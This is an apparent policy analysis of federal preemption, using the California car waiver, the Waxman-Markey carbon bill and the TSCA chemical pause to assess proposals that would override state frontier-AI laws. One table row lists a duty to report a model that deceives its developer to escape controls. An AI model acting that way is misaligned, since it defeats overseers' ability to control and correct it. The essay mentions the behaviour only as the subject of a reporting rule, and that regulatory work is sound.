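DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, extended the theory to climate change. They argue that state laws can lead industry and its opponents to demand federal regulation at the same time. Industry wants to replace the state rules, which DeShazo and Freeman call defensive preemption. Environmentalists and state governments want national standards because these help solve a collective action problem and spread the burden of regulation. The two sides may therefore agree that Congress should act but disagree about whether federal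 standards should be a floor or a ceiling for state rules.

In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, Johnston (2014) offers a rival theory that puts less weight on companies. Johnston argues that older industrial states were already moving towards regulating pollution themselves, and that by supporting federal minimum standards they could impose similar burdens on less developed states that competed with them.

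Johnston's theory fits factories better than it fits AI. A state with strict limits on smoke may lose a factory to a neighbour with none. State AI laws usually apply to companies that serve the state's residents, wherever those companies are based, so a developer gains little by moving. A strict state therefore has less reason to want Congress to bind other states. AI companies' calls for a single national rule are closer to what Elliott, Ackerman and Millian described.

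### Regional carbon markets

By 2009, 23 states had joined plans for regional carbon markets. In such a market, governments cap total emissions and issue permits, called allowances, that each let a company emit one ton. Companies that cut their emissions can sell allowances they don't need.

| Market | Participating US states in 2009 | Start | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), for power plants in the northeast | 10 | January 2009 | Continued, though New Jersey left at the end of 2011 |
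| Western Climate Initiative | 7, including California | Planned for January 2012 | California opened its market in 2013; the other six states left |
| Midwestern Greenhouse Gas Reduction Accord | 6 | None | Never opened |

Congress was debating a national market at the same time. Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey published a draft in March 2009 and introduced the American Clean Energy and Security Act on May 15. A House committee approved it six days later (Holt and Whitney 2009, *Greenhouse Gas Legislation*), and the House passed it on June 26 by 219 votes to 212.

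State officials could expect a federal climate bill to displace their carbon markets in some way, even if it contained little about them. In a law article on state carbon markets and an earlier Senate climate bill, Schramm called field preemption "a brooding presence". Under that doctrine, a court might have inferred that a detailed national market left no room for a state one.

Section 861 of the draft Waxman-Markey bill said that no state could "implement or enforce a cap" on federally capped emissions from 2012 through 2017 (Legal Planet's *Waxman bill on state cap-and-trade efforts* (2009)). According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Waxman-Markey*, this was the only provision in the draft that expressly preempted state law, so states could have kept other climate policies, such as renewable electricity requirements. The analysis describes the suspension as lasting five years,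 but the dates cover six.

According to another Center for Progressive Reform analysis, the aim was to let the federal market start without having to fit around existing state markets. Companies holding RGGI or California allowances could have exchanged them for federal ones, so they would not have lost everything they had paid for. States could apparently have restarted their markets after 2017 if they found the federal one too weak.

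After the House vote, the proposed suspension gave the western states a much stronger reason to wait than it gave RGGI's members. If a carbon market costs a state 5 units to set up and brings benefits of 2 units a year, RGGI would have produced benefits of 6 units in the three years before the suspension, more than its cost. Its members had also already done most of the work. The western market was due to open in January 2012, the month the suspension would have begun, so it would have produced no benefits until 2018.

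### Which states waited for Congress

The western states mostly kept planning. They published a detailed design for their carbon market in July 2010, the same month that Senate leaders gave up on a climate bill. Legislatures in Washington and Oregon had failed to authorise carbon markets in 2009. They may have been waiting for Congress, but the country was also in a deep recession.

The Midwestern accord looks more like deference. The advisory group that drafted its rules preferred a national market and treated a regional one as the alternative if Congress didn't create a national one. However, the six states didn't open their regional market after the federal bill failed, so they may have been unwilling to run one whatever Congress did.

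In February 2010, while the Senate was still working on a climate bill, Governor Jan Brewer announced that Arizona would not take part in the Western Climate Initiative's carbon market because it could harm the economy during the downturn. Brewer, a Republican, had replaced the Democrat who took Arizona into the initiative. In New Mexico, a state board adopted rules for a carbon market on November 2, 2010, the same day voters elected a governor who opposed them.

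Arizona, Montana, New Mexico, Oregon, Utah and Washington formally left the western initiative in November 2011. New Jersey's governor had announced that May that the state would leave RGGI, arguing that it did not reduce emissions. The federal bill had been dead for more than a year by then, so an expected federal law can't explain any of these departures.

California went ahead with its climate law. In November 2010, about 62% of its voters rejected Proposition 23, which would have suspended the law until unemployment fell to 5.5% for a year. The state adopted its market rules over the following year.

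The number of states in a carbon market or planning one fell from 23 in 2009 to ten at the start of 2012, despite the failure of the Waxman-Markey bill. If states had been holding back because of the bill, its failure should have led to a burst of new carbon markets. The defeat may even have discouraged states, since it showed how unpopular carbon caps had become. Still, Wallach (2012), in *U.S. Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, judged that climate rules were growing in importance at the state, regional and national levels, even though Congress had failed to pass a new law.

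### The 2016 chemicals law

State laws helped bring about reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial and household chemicals. According to Perkins Coie's *Implications of New Lautenberg Act's Sweeping Changes*, EPA had banned only five chemicals under TSCA since 1976, and many states passed their own restrictions because the act did little to preempt them. As these restrictions multiplied, companies grew more worried about a patchwork of state rules. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* also reports that federal reform gained momentum as state laws emerged.

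Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 reform, recalled that avoiding such a patchwork was one of the main reasons chemical manufacturers supported it (Holland & Knight's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026)). That fits the theory of Elliott, Ackerman and Millian. But some environmental groups also supported it because it gave EPA more power. Their support is closer to DeShazo and Freeman's version.

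Under the reform, EPA designates some chemicals as high priority and evaluates whether each poses an unreasonable risk. During the evaluation, states may not adopt new restrictions on that chemical. Lawyers call this "pause preemption." The table shows how a state's freedom to restrict a chemical changes over time, using the deadlines from Gotting, Votaw and Timmel in Bloomberg Law's *Practitioner Insights* (2017).

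| Stage | Time limit | Can a state adopt a new restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| EPA designates the chemical and decides what its evaluation will cover | 6 months | Yes |
| EPA evaluates the chemical | 3 years from the start, or 3½ with an extension | No, unless it gets a waiver |
| EPA writes a rule, if it finds an unreasonable risk | Up to 4 more years | Yes |
| EPA's rule takes effect, or EPA finds no unreasonable risk | None | No, with some exceptions |

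The pause begins when EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation, which lists the uses and hazards it will study. It ends when EPA publishes the evaluation or misses the deadline (U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). If EPA takes the full six months to publish the scope, the pause lasts up to two and a half years, or three with the extension.

A state can still restrict uses outside the scope. If EPA were studying a flame retardant in furniture but not in toys, for example, a state could ban it in toys. Several kinds of state law also escape the pause:

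- restrictions that the state adopted before EPA published the scope;
- rules under a state law that was in force on August 31, 2003, such as California's Proposition 65, even if the state writes the rule later;
- duties to report or monitor chemicals, unless federal law already requires the same information;
- most rules on air, water and waste;
- lawsuits over injuries and damage.

The pause also does not apply to the first ten chemicals EPA evaluated or to any evaluation a manufacturer requests, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*.

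A state that wants to act during the pause can apply for a waiver. EPA must grant it if the restriction has a basis in peer-reviewed science, would not unduly burden trade between states and would not make anyone violate federal law. EPA must also grant a waiver if the state proposed its rule early enough, usually before EPA published the scope. If EPA doesn't decide within 110 days, the state gets the waiver automatically. EPA has far more discretion over waivers from the permanent ban that follows its final rule.

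### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

The law rewards states that legislate before EPA publishes a scope. A restriction adopted before then can stay in force until EPA's final rule, which may come seven years after the evaluation starts. If the restriction has a cost of 5 and benefits of 2 a year, its total benefits could be about 13.

A state that misses the window may do better not to restrict the chemical at all. If it gets a waiver and EPA's rule follows two years later, the restriction brings benefits of 4, less than its cost. The environmental group EDF (2016) in effect predicted this suppression. It expected few states to restrict a chemical during the pause, because EPA's final action would displace the restriction "at most a few years later".

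The prediction depended on EPA finishing on time, which it has rarely done. EPA selected its first ten chemicals in December 2016. *TSCA Roundup* (Freedhoff, Karakitsos and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 EPA had issued final rules for only five of them. EPA had proposed rules for three others and completed evaluations for the remaining two without proposing rules. A state that judged EPA by this record would expect a restriction to last much longer than EDF assumed, and would have less reason to wait.

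### How often the pause has applied

The pause has applied to one group of 20 chemicals, which EPA designated in December 2019. EPA published the scopes of their evaluations in September 2020 and missed the deadline for all 20. The pause therefore ended by June 2023, three and a half years after the evaluations began.

EPA designated five more chemicals in December 2024, including vinyl chloride, which is used to make PVC plastic. It should have published their scopes by June 2025. It issued a draft for vinyl chloride but did not finish it in 2025, according to Bergeson & Campbell, and the scopes were still outstanding in mid-2026 (Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*). Because EPA missed this deadline too, states can still restrict these chemicals first.

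New York and Washington State continued to pursue restrictions that industry lawyers thought the pause covered. Clark and Gotting (July 2022) told clients in *Pause or Play?* that the pause applied to a flame retardant that New York was banning from furniture and electronic displays, and to six chemicals that Washington was reviewing, all either flame retardants or phthalates, which make plastic flexible.

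The trade group ACA urged Washington to let EPA finish evaluating phthalates before adopting restrictions, arguing that national rules would largely address the state's concerns. Washington adopted its restrictions anyway on May 31, 2023. By then the pause had either ended or had about three weeks left, depending on whether EPA could count the six-month extension. The state seems to have chosen the date to meet a legal deadline rather than to avoid the pause. A 2019 state law, passed before EPA designated the chemicals, required the rules by June 1, 2023 (Washington State Department of Ecology's *Concise Explanatory Statement* (2023)).

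Washington prepared for displacement differently, with a fallback clause. If a federal rule later voids one of the state's bans, manufacturers must instead report each year which products contain the chemical and how much (Washington State Department of Ecology's *WSR 23-12-044* (2023)). The clause relies on TSCA's exception for reporting duties, a theory of preemption that Kelley Drye's *Washington State Adopts Restrictions and Reporting Requirements for PFAS* calls innovative. It makes acting early more worthwhile, because the state would keep part of its law without having to pass another. A state AI law could include a similar clause. For example, if Congress displaced the 72-hour rule for AI developers, the clause could replace it with a duty on every company to report dangerous accidents.

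Few other states acted after the pause ended. Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA’s Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (May 2026) reported that EPA's delays had left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals, but that few had developed rules like TSCA's for them. If the pause had been the main obstacle, more states would probably have acted in the three years after it ended. They may still have been waiting for EPA's final rules, which would override theirs. They may also have lacked the staff to assess these chemicals, or cared more about other chemicals.

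### State chemical laws since 2016

States have been very active on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals found in non-stick pans and waterproof clothing. None of the 20 chemicals under the pause were PFAS. Chatlani (2024) reports that Safer States, an alliance of environmental health groups, counted 155 PFAS policies in 30 states since 2007, most of them from the previous five years. Minnesota adopted the broadest package in 2023, including a ban on all unnecessary uses by 2032 (Valenzuela 2023).

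The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *PFAS Policy Dashboard* lists 233 PFAS laws from 2016 to 2024, far more than Safer States counted over a longer period, so the two must define a law or policy differently. By the institute's count, legislators introduced 195 PFAS bills in 2025, the most of any year since 2016.

The 2016 reform didn't stop states from regulating chemicals. Safer States (2026) counted another 25 policies on toxic chemicals in 12 states in the first part of 2026. According to Holland & Knight, Freedhoff doubted that anyone closely involved in the reform had expected states to stop.

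These totals can't show whether the pause suppressed state laws, because it covered only 20 of the thousands of chemicals on the market. States might have turned to PFAS because the pause did not cover them, much as state legislators might turn to AI bills that Congress has promised to spare. But the discovery of PFAS in drinking water would have drawn states' attention anyway. A better test would compare the 20 chemicals with similar ones that EPA had not designated. If the pause suppressed state laws, states should have restricted the 20 less than the similar chemicals between September 2020 and June 2023, and caught up afterwards. The shortage of new rules since 2023 suggests they did not catch up.

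### Lessons for the AI proposals

The three environmental designs would have quite different effects on a state that wanted to impose the 72-hour reporting rule on AI developers.

| Design | Effect on a 72-hour rule already in force | Effect on a state that has not yet passed one |
|---|---|---|
| California car waiver | Survives only in the favoured state, and only with federal permission | Can copy the favoured state's rule or follow the federal one |
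| Waxman-Markey suspension | The state can't enforce it for six years | The state can pass it but must wait to enforce it |
| Chemical pause | Stays in force until a federal rule replaces it | Must wait up to three years, or get a waiver |

None of the main AI proposals would give one state the privilege California has over cars. The floor preemption that Representative Trahan has called for comes closest, but it would let every state write stricter rules, so it would do less to limit the patchwork of state laws. A version of the car waiver for AI might let states choose between the federal rules and the similar frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

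The comparison with cars does not hold for rules on how developers build their models. A carmaker can sell different versions of a car in California and Texas, but an AI developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so a strict state rule on training could change the product for the whole country. This difference matters less for a reporting duty such as the 72-hour rule, because a developer can send a report to one state without changing its model.

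The Waxman-Markey suspension most resembles the three-year override in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. Each would have displaced a particular kind of state law for a fixed time and put federal rules in its place. But the climate bill would have let companies exchange state allowances for federal ones. A company that had built a reporting system to comply with a state AI law would have had nothing comparable to exchange, though it might have been able to adapt the system to the federal rules.

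Like the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, the chemical pause limits state regulation before any federal rule exists. Otherwise, the pause is much milder. It spares existing laws, whereas the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing them. It also begins only after EPA has started work on a specific chemical, and it ends if EPA misses its deadline.

EPA's lateness is the most useful warning for Congress, because a federal AI agency could fall behind in the same way. Freedhoff blames the 2016 law's failure to work as intended on poor execution, especially a lack of funding. Under TSCA, EPA's delays at least return power to the states, because the permanent ban on state restrictions begins only when EPA acts. The moratorium had no provision for this kind of delay.

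## What is gained and lost when lower governments wait

A state that waits for a federal AI law spares companies an extra set of rules but leaves its residents without protection in the meantime. Waiting can be worthwhile if Congress acts soon. But if Congress never acts, the loss to residents keeps growing, even though no federal law would have made the state's own work redundant.

### The case for waiting

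A company that serves customers in many states has to track what each state's law requires, where the laws differ and how they change. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that experts warned this would be hardest for smaller technology companies, since companies such as OpenAI can afford the lawyers. Kara Lowe, who heads the KC Tech Council, told S&P that Midwestern companies struggled to innovate amid "a lack of clarity around what will happen". That uncertainty comes both from state laws and from the possibility that a federal bill will override them, so waiting for Congress can prolong it.

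Legislators who wait may also avoid early mistakes. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. A thief could run a copy of a frontier model for months before the developer had to tell the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same condition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still a bill, leaves it out.

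Waiting also stops a few large states from setting rules for everyone else. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "essentially a national framework", but people in the other 47 states had no vote on them. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that many state AI bills impose costs far outside the state, even on small developers with no ties to it.

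That complaint about small developers is a weak objection to the frontier laws, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the lighter ones apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The benefits of a state's law also reach people in other states. If California's law leads a developer to guard its model more carefully, people in Texas are safer too.

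Finally, if a state waits, it doesn't spend time on a law that Congress then overrides, and companies don't have to comply first with the state law and then with the federal one.

### How much a patchwork costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws comes from privacy. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimates that state privacy laws could cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year, including $20 billion to $23 billion for small businesses. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that receives money from technology companies and favours a single federal law.

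One analysis estimated what each state's law would cost the whole economy, then added up the shares that fell outside the state. It estimated that California's law would cost $78 billion a year, including $32 billion outside California.

Counting out-of-state costs does not measure the cost of differences between laws. If California and Texas passed identical privacy laws, a Texas company with Californian customers could meet both with one system, but its spending on Californian customers would still count as an out-of-state cost. Measuring the cost of the differences would require comparing 50 differing laws with a single law that was equally strict.

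An earlier ITIF estimate suggests that a law's strictness affects costs more than its uniformity does. In 2019 the think tank calculated that a federal law resembling California's or the EU's would cost about $122 billion a year and a narrower one about $6.5 billion, though both would apply uniformly across the country. Most of the larger figure came from limits on how companies could use data and target advertisements, and much less from compliance work. If the narrow federal law replaced 50 state laws, companies would save a great deal, but mainly because their customers would have fewer rights.

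Another widely cited figure, $55 billion, comes from a 2019 assessment for California's attorney general. It is an estimate of the initial cost of complying with California's privacy act alone, so it doesn't measure the cost of a patchwork either. The assessment assumed that the act would cover 75% of the state's businesses, which seems high for a law aimed mainly at companies with revenue above $25 million or data on at least 50,000 people, households or devices. The assessment does support the concern about small companies. It put the average initial cost at $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500, which works out to $5,000 per employee for a business with ten staff and $2,000 for one with a thousand.

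The argument about AI relies more on counting bills, although most bills fail and many that pass impose no requirements on AI companies. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions". The Free State Foundation (2026), which also worries about state regulation, counted 726 pending in March 2026.

Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted enacted laws for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family life. Of 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that dealt with AI in some way, 33 contained rules specifically for developers or deployers. That is 12%, and the 33 laws came from only 12 states. Some of them bind only businesses that use AI, so the share that binds developers is probably smaller. (The memo contains a second, unrelated 12%, which is the share of AI bills introduced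 in 2025 that became law.)

The count of 33 may be too low, because MultiState counted 26 for 2025 alone, which would leave only seven for the two previous years. Even if the true number were twice as high, about three-quarters of the laws would contain no such rules.

A few laws can still be expensive, since one demanding California law may cost a developer more than fifty study committees would. The Future of Privacy Forum classed only 2.9% of the 210 state bills in its 2025 review, or about six, as concerning frontier or foundation models, but those six could matter more to OpenAI than the rest.

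How much the laws differ probably matters more than how many there are. Suppose a developer spends 100 units on an incident-reporting system for one state. Each further state adds 5 units if its definitions match the first state's and 40 if they don't.

| Number of states | Total cost if definitions match | Total cost if definitions differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110 | 180 |
| 20 | 195 | 860 |

The frontier laws are closer to the matching case, although lawyers describe them differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say Illinois has added to a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging. State chatbot laws seem to vary more. StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* describes researchers' concern that inconsistent definitions make compliance harder and may not make children safer.

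If that is right, the FRONTIER Act would remove the patchwork where it is least burdensome. It would override the frontier laws, which are similar to one another, but spare the rules that protect children from chatbots, which vary more.

### The case against waiting

Residents lose whatever the postponed law would have given them. When a Virginia committee put off a bill on health insurers until 2027, patients lost the chance to learn before then how their insurers used AI to manage claims. A later law would probably not help someone whose insurer had already refused a claim.

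Waiting also gives companies less reason to accept federal regulation. Carmakers and chemical manufacturers accepted it after states had begun to regulate them. A company that faces no state law may prefer that Congress not regulate it either. If every state waits for a federal law, that law becomes less likely. But state pressure can backfire, as it did with California's spam law.

The gap can also become permanent, because a failed federal bill doesn't revive the state bills that legislators put aside for it. For example, states did not rush to create new carbon markets after the federal carbon bill failed.

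### Too few experiments, or the wrong ones

States that wait cannot show Congress which rules work. But economists doubt that states would run enough useful experiments even if no federal law were pending.

In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), Susan Rose-Ackerman argued that politicians who want to be reelected have a reason to let others try a risky new policy first. A politician who tries it takes the blame if it fails. If it succeeds, politicians elsewhere can copy it without having taken the risk. Those who do act will tend to choose safe projects, though a politician who expects to lose the next election has less to fear and may take more risk.

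The 2015 published version of Callander and Harstad's two-district model suggests that states may also experiment with policies that are too different from each other. Even if the districts prefer somewhat different policies, they would learn most by trying similar ones, because each could then use the other's results. But each district also wants its neighbour to run its own trial, and can encourage this by choosing a policy the neighbour would not want to copy.

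A central government can correct this if it will later impose one successful policy on both districts, because each district then moves towards a policy the other could accept.

The three frontier laws are much more alike than the model predicts for states left to themselves. New York's legislature passed its own version in 2025 and then replaced much of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The prospect of becoming the national model and industry pressure may have encouraged this similarity.

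When states pass similar laws, companies save money but legislators learn less from the results. All three states repeated California's condition that a developer has to report a theft of model weights only if it leads to injury. If one state had left that condition out, the others could have seen how many more reports it received and whether the extra reports were useful.

The remaining differences could still be informative. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows 72 hours, so officials could check whether faster reports are less complete. Only Illinois requires audits, but they begin in 2028, and its first public summary of incidents is not due until January 2029. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, it would choose annual audits for the whole country before Illinois had completed one. Callander and Harstad's remedy depends on the central government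 choosing after it can see the results of the experiments.

### From state laws to the federal bill

Federal legislation has already borrowed text from state laws. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as the three state laws and also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, including the thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

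The changes the sponsors made over seven weeks are more revealing. The table compares the state laws with the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act and the July bill. Details of the June draft come from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
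| Report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| File details of the company's owners | No | Every two years | Every year | No | Every year |
| Pay for an independent review | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Every six months | Every year, with extra reviews for the largest developers |
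| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Between June and July, the sponsors adopted the 72-hour deadline used by New York and Illinois, added an ownership filing and restored the duty to report deceptive models. If New York and Illinois had waited for Congress, the only state deadline available to copy would have been California's 15 days.

Some of the bill's wording is too specific to be a coincidence. Like the Illinois law, the bill bars a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the results, lets the developer restrict the auditor's note-taking, and requires the developer to keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. As in New York and Illinois, the ownership filing must list anyone who has held 5% or more of a private developer in the past five years.

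Shared wording shows where the drafters got their text, but not why they wrote a bill. AI companies may have asked for federal rules that matched the systems they were already building. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets of the bill's override, so those laws evidently prompted the override.

Other parts go beyond anything in the three state laws. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety frameworks and suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also license the organisations that assess the largest developers. (Virginia's legislature considered a licensing scheme of this kind in 2026 but settled for a study.)

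The bill drops the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, though that protection might return separately, since the bill contains only part of the draft. The protections in California and Illinois would probably survive, because the override covers what developers must disclose, report and have audited, and does not mention how they treat whistleblowers.

A single federal rule can also be harder to correct. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models using less computing power than the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, and the override might prevent states from covering them first. California's law instead requires officials to recommend changes to its definitions every year, whether the evidence supports broadening or narrowing them.

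States can limit duplication without waiting. All three laws let a developer meet the state's reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has approved as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois could accept federal compliance for its whole act if the federal law also required equivalent audits. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules look strict enough to qualify, so a developer might need only one reporting system even if Congress overrode no state laws. However, California and New York would each have to choose to approve the federal rule, and companies may not want to rely on that.

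### A two-year gap with two endings

The value of waiting depends heavily on what happens at the end of the gap. Suppose a state is considering a reporting law worth 4 a year to its residents. Companies would pay 3 to set up a system and 2 a year to run it, and the state would pay 2 to create the programme. The net benefit is therefore 2 a year and the one-time cost is 5, as in earlier examples.

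Suppose the state waits because Congress may pass an identical rule in two years. The table compares how each group fares in that case with how it would fare if the state passed its law now. The last row covers ten years.

| What happens after two years | Residents | Companies | State government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule, and companies would have had to rebuild their systems | −8 | +7 | +2 | +1 |
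| Federal rule, and companies could have reused their systems | −8 | +4 | +2 | −2 |
| No federal rule, and the state then passes its law | −8 | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| No federal rule, and the state never passes its law | −40 | +23 | +2 | −15 |

Waiting produces an overall gain only in the first row, where companies would otherwise have paid to set up two systems. If the state and federal rules are similar enough for one system to serve both, waiting produces an overall loss. The FRONTIER Act resembles the New York and Illinois laws, which weakens the case for having waited on frontier models.

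Whether a state should wait also depends on how readily it would act if the federal bill failed. Suppose companies would have to rebuild their systems if Congress acted. A state that would pass its own law as soon as the federal bill failed should wait only if the chance of a federal rule is above 80%. For a state that would never return to the subject, the threshold is about 94%. A legislature could reduce the risk of ending up with no law by passing one now that takes effect in two years unless Congress acts first.

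Residents bear the loss in every row, but they may not notice it. Suppose the benefit of 4 a year comes from preventing an accident that has a 10% chance of happening each year and would do 40 in damage. There is then an 81% chance that no accident happens during a two-year gap, in which case waiting will seem to have done no harm. Over ten years, that chance falls to 35%.

Who is harmed by a delay depends on the law. Delaying a chatbot law mainly harms children and their parents, while delaying a law on hiring software harms job applicants. Delaying a frontier AI law also puts people in other states at risk, because state borders would not contain a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Legislators who decide to wait may give little weight to the interests of people in other states.

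Delay also saves some companies more than others. California's legislature found that the major AI developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a delay saves them less than it saves a competitor that publishes nothing. Small companies save nothing when a state postpones a frontier law that doesn't apply to them, but they have more to gain from delays to privacy or chatbot laws, which can apply to much smaller businesses. If the federal rule arrives, small companies in states that acted early are the most likely to struggle to pay for a second system.
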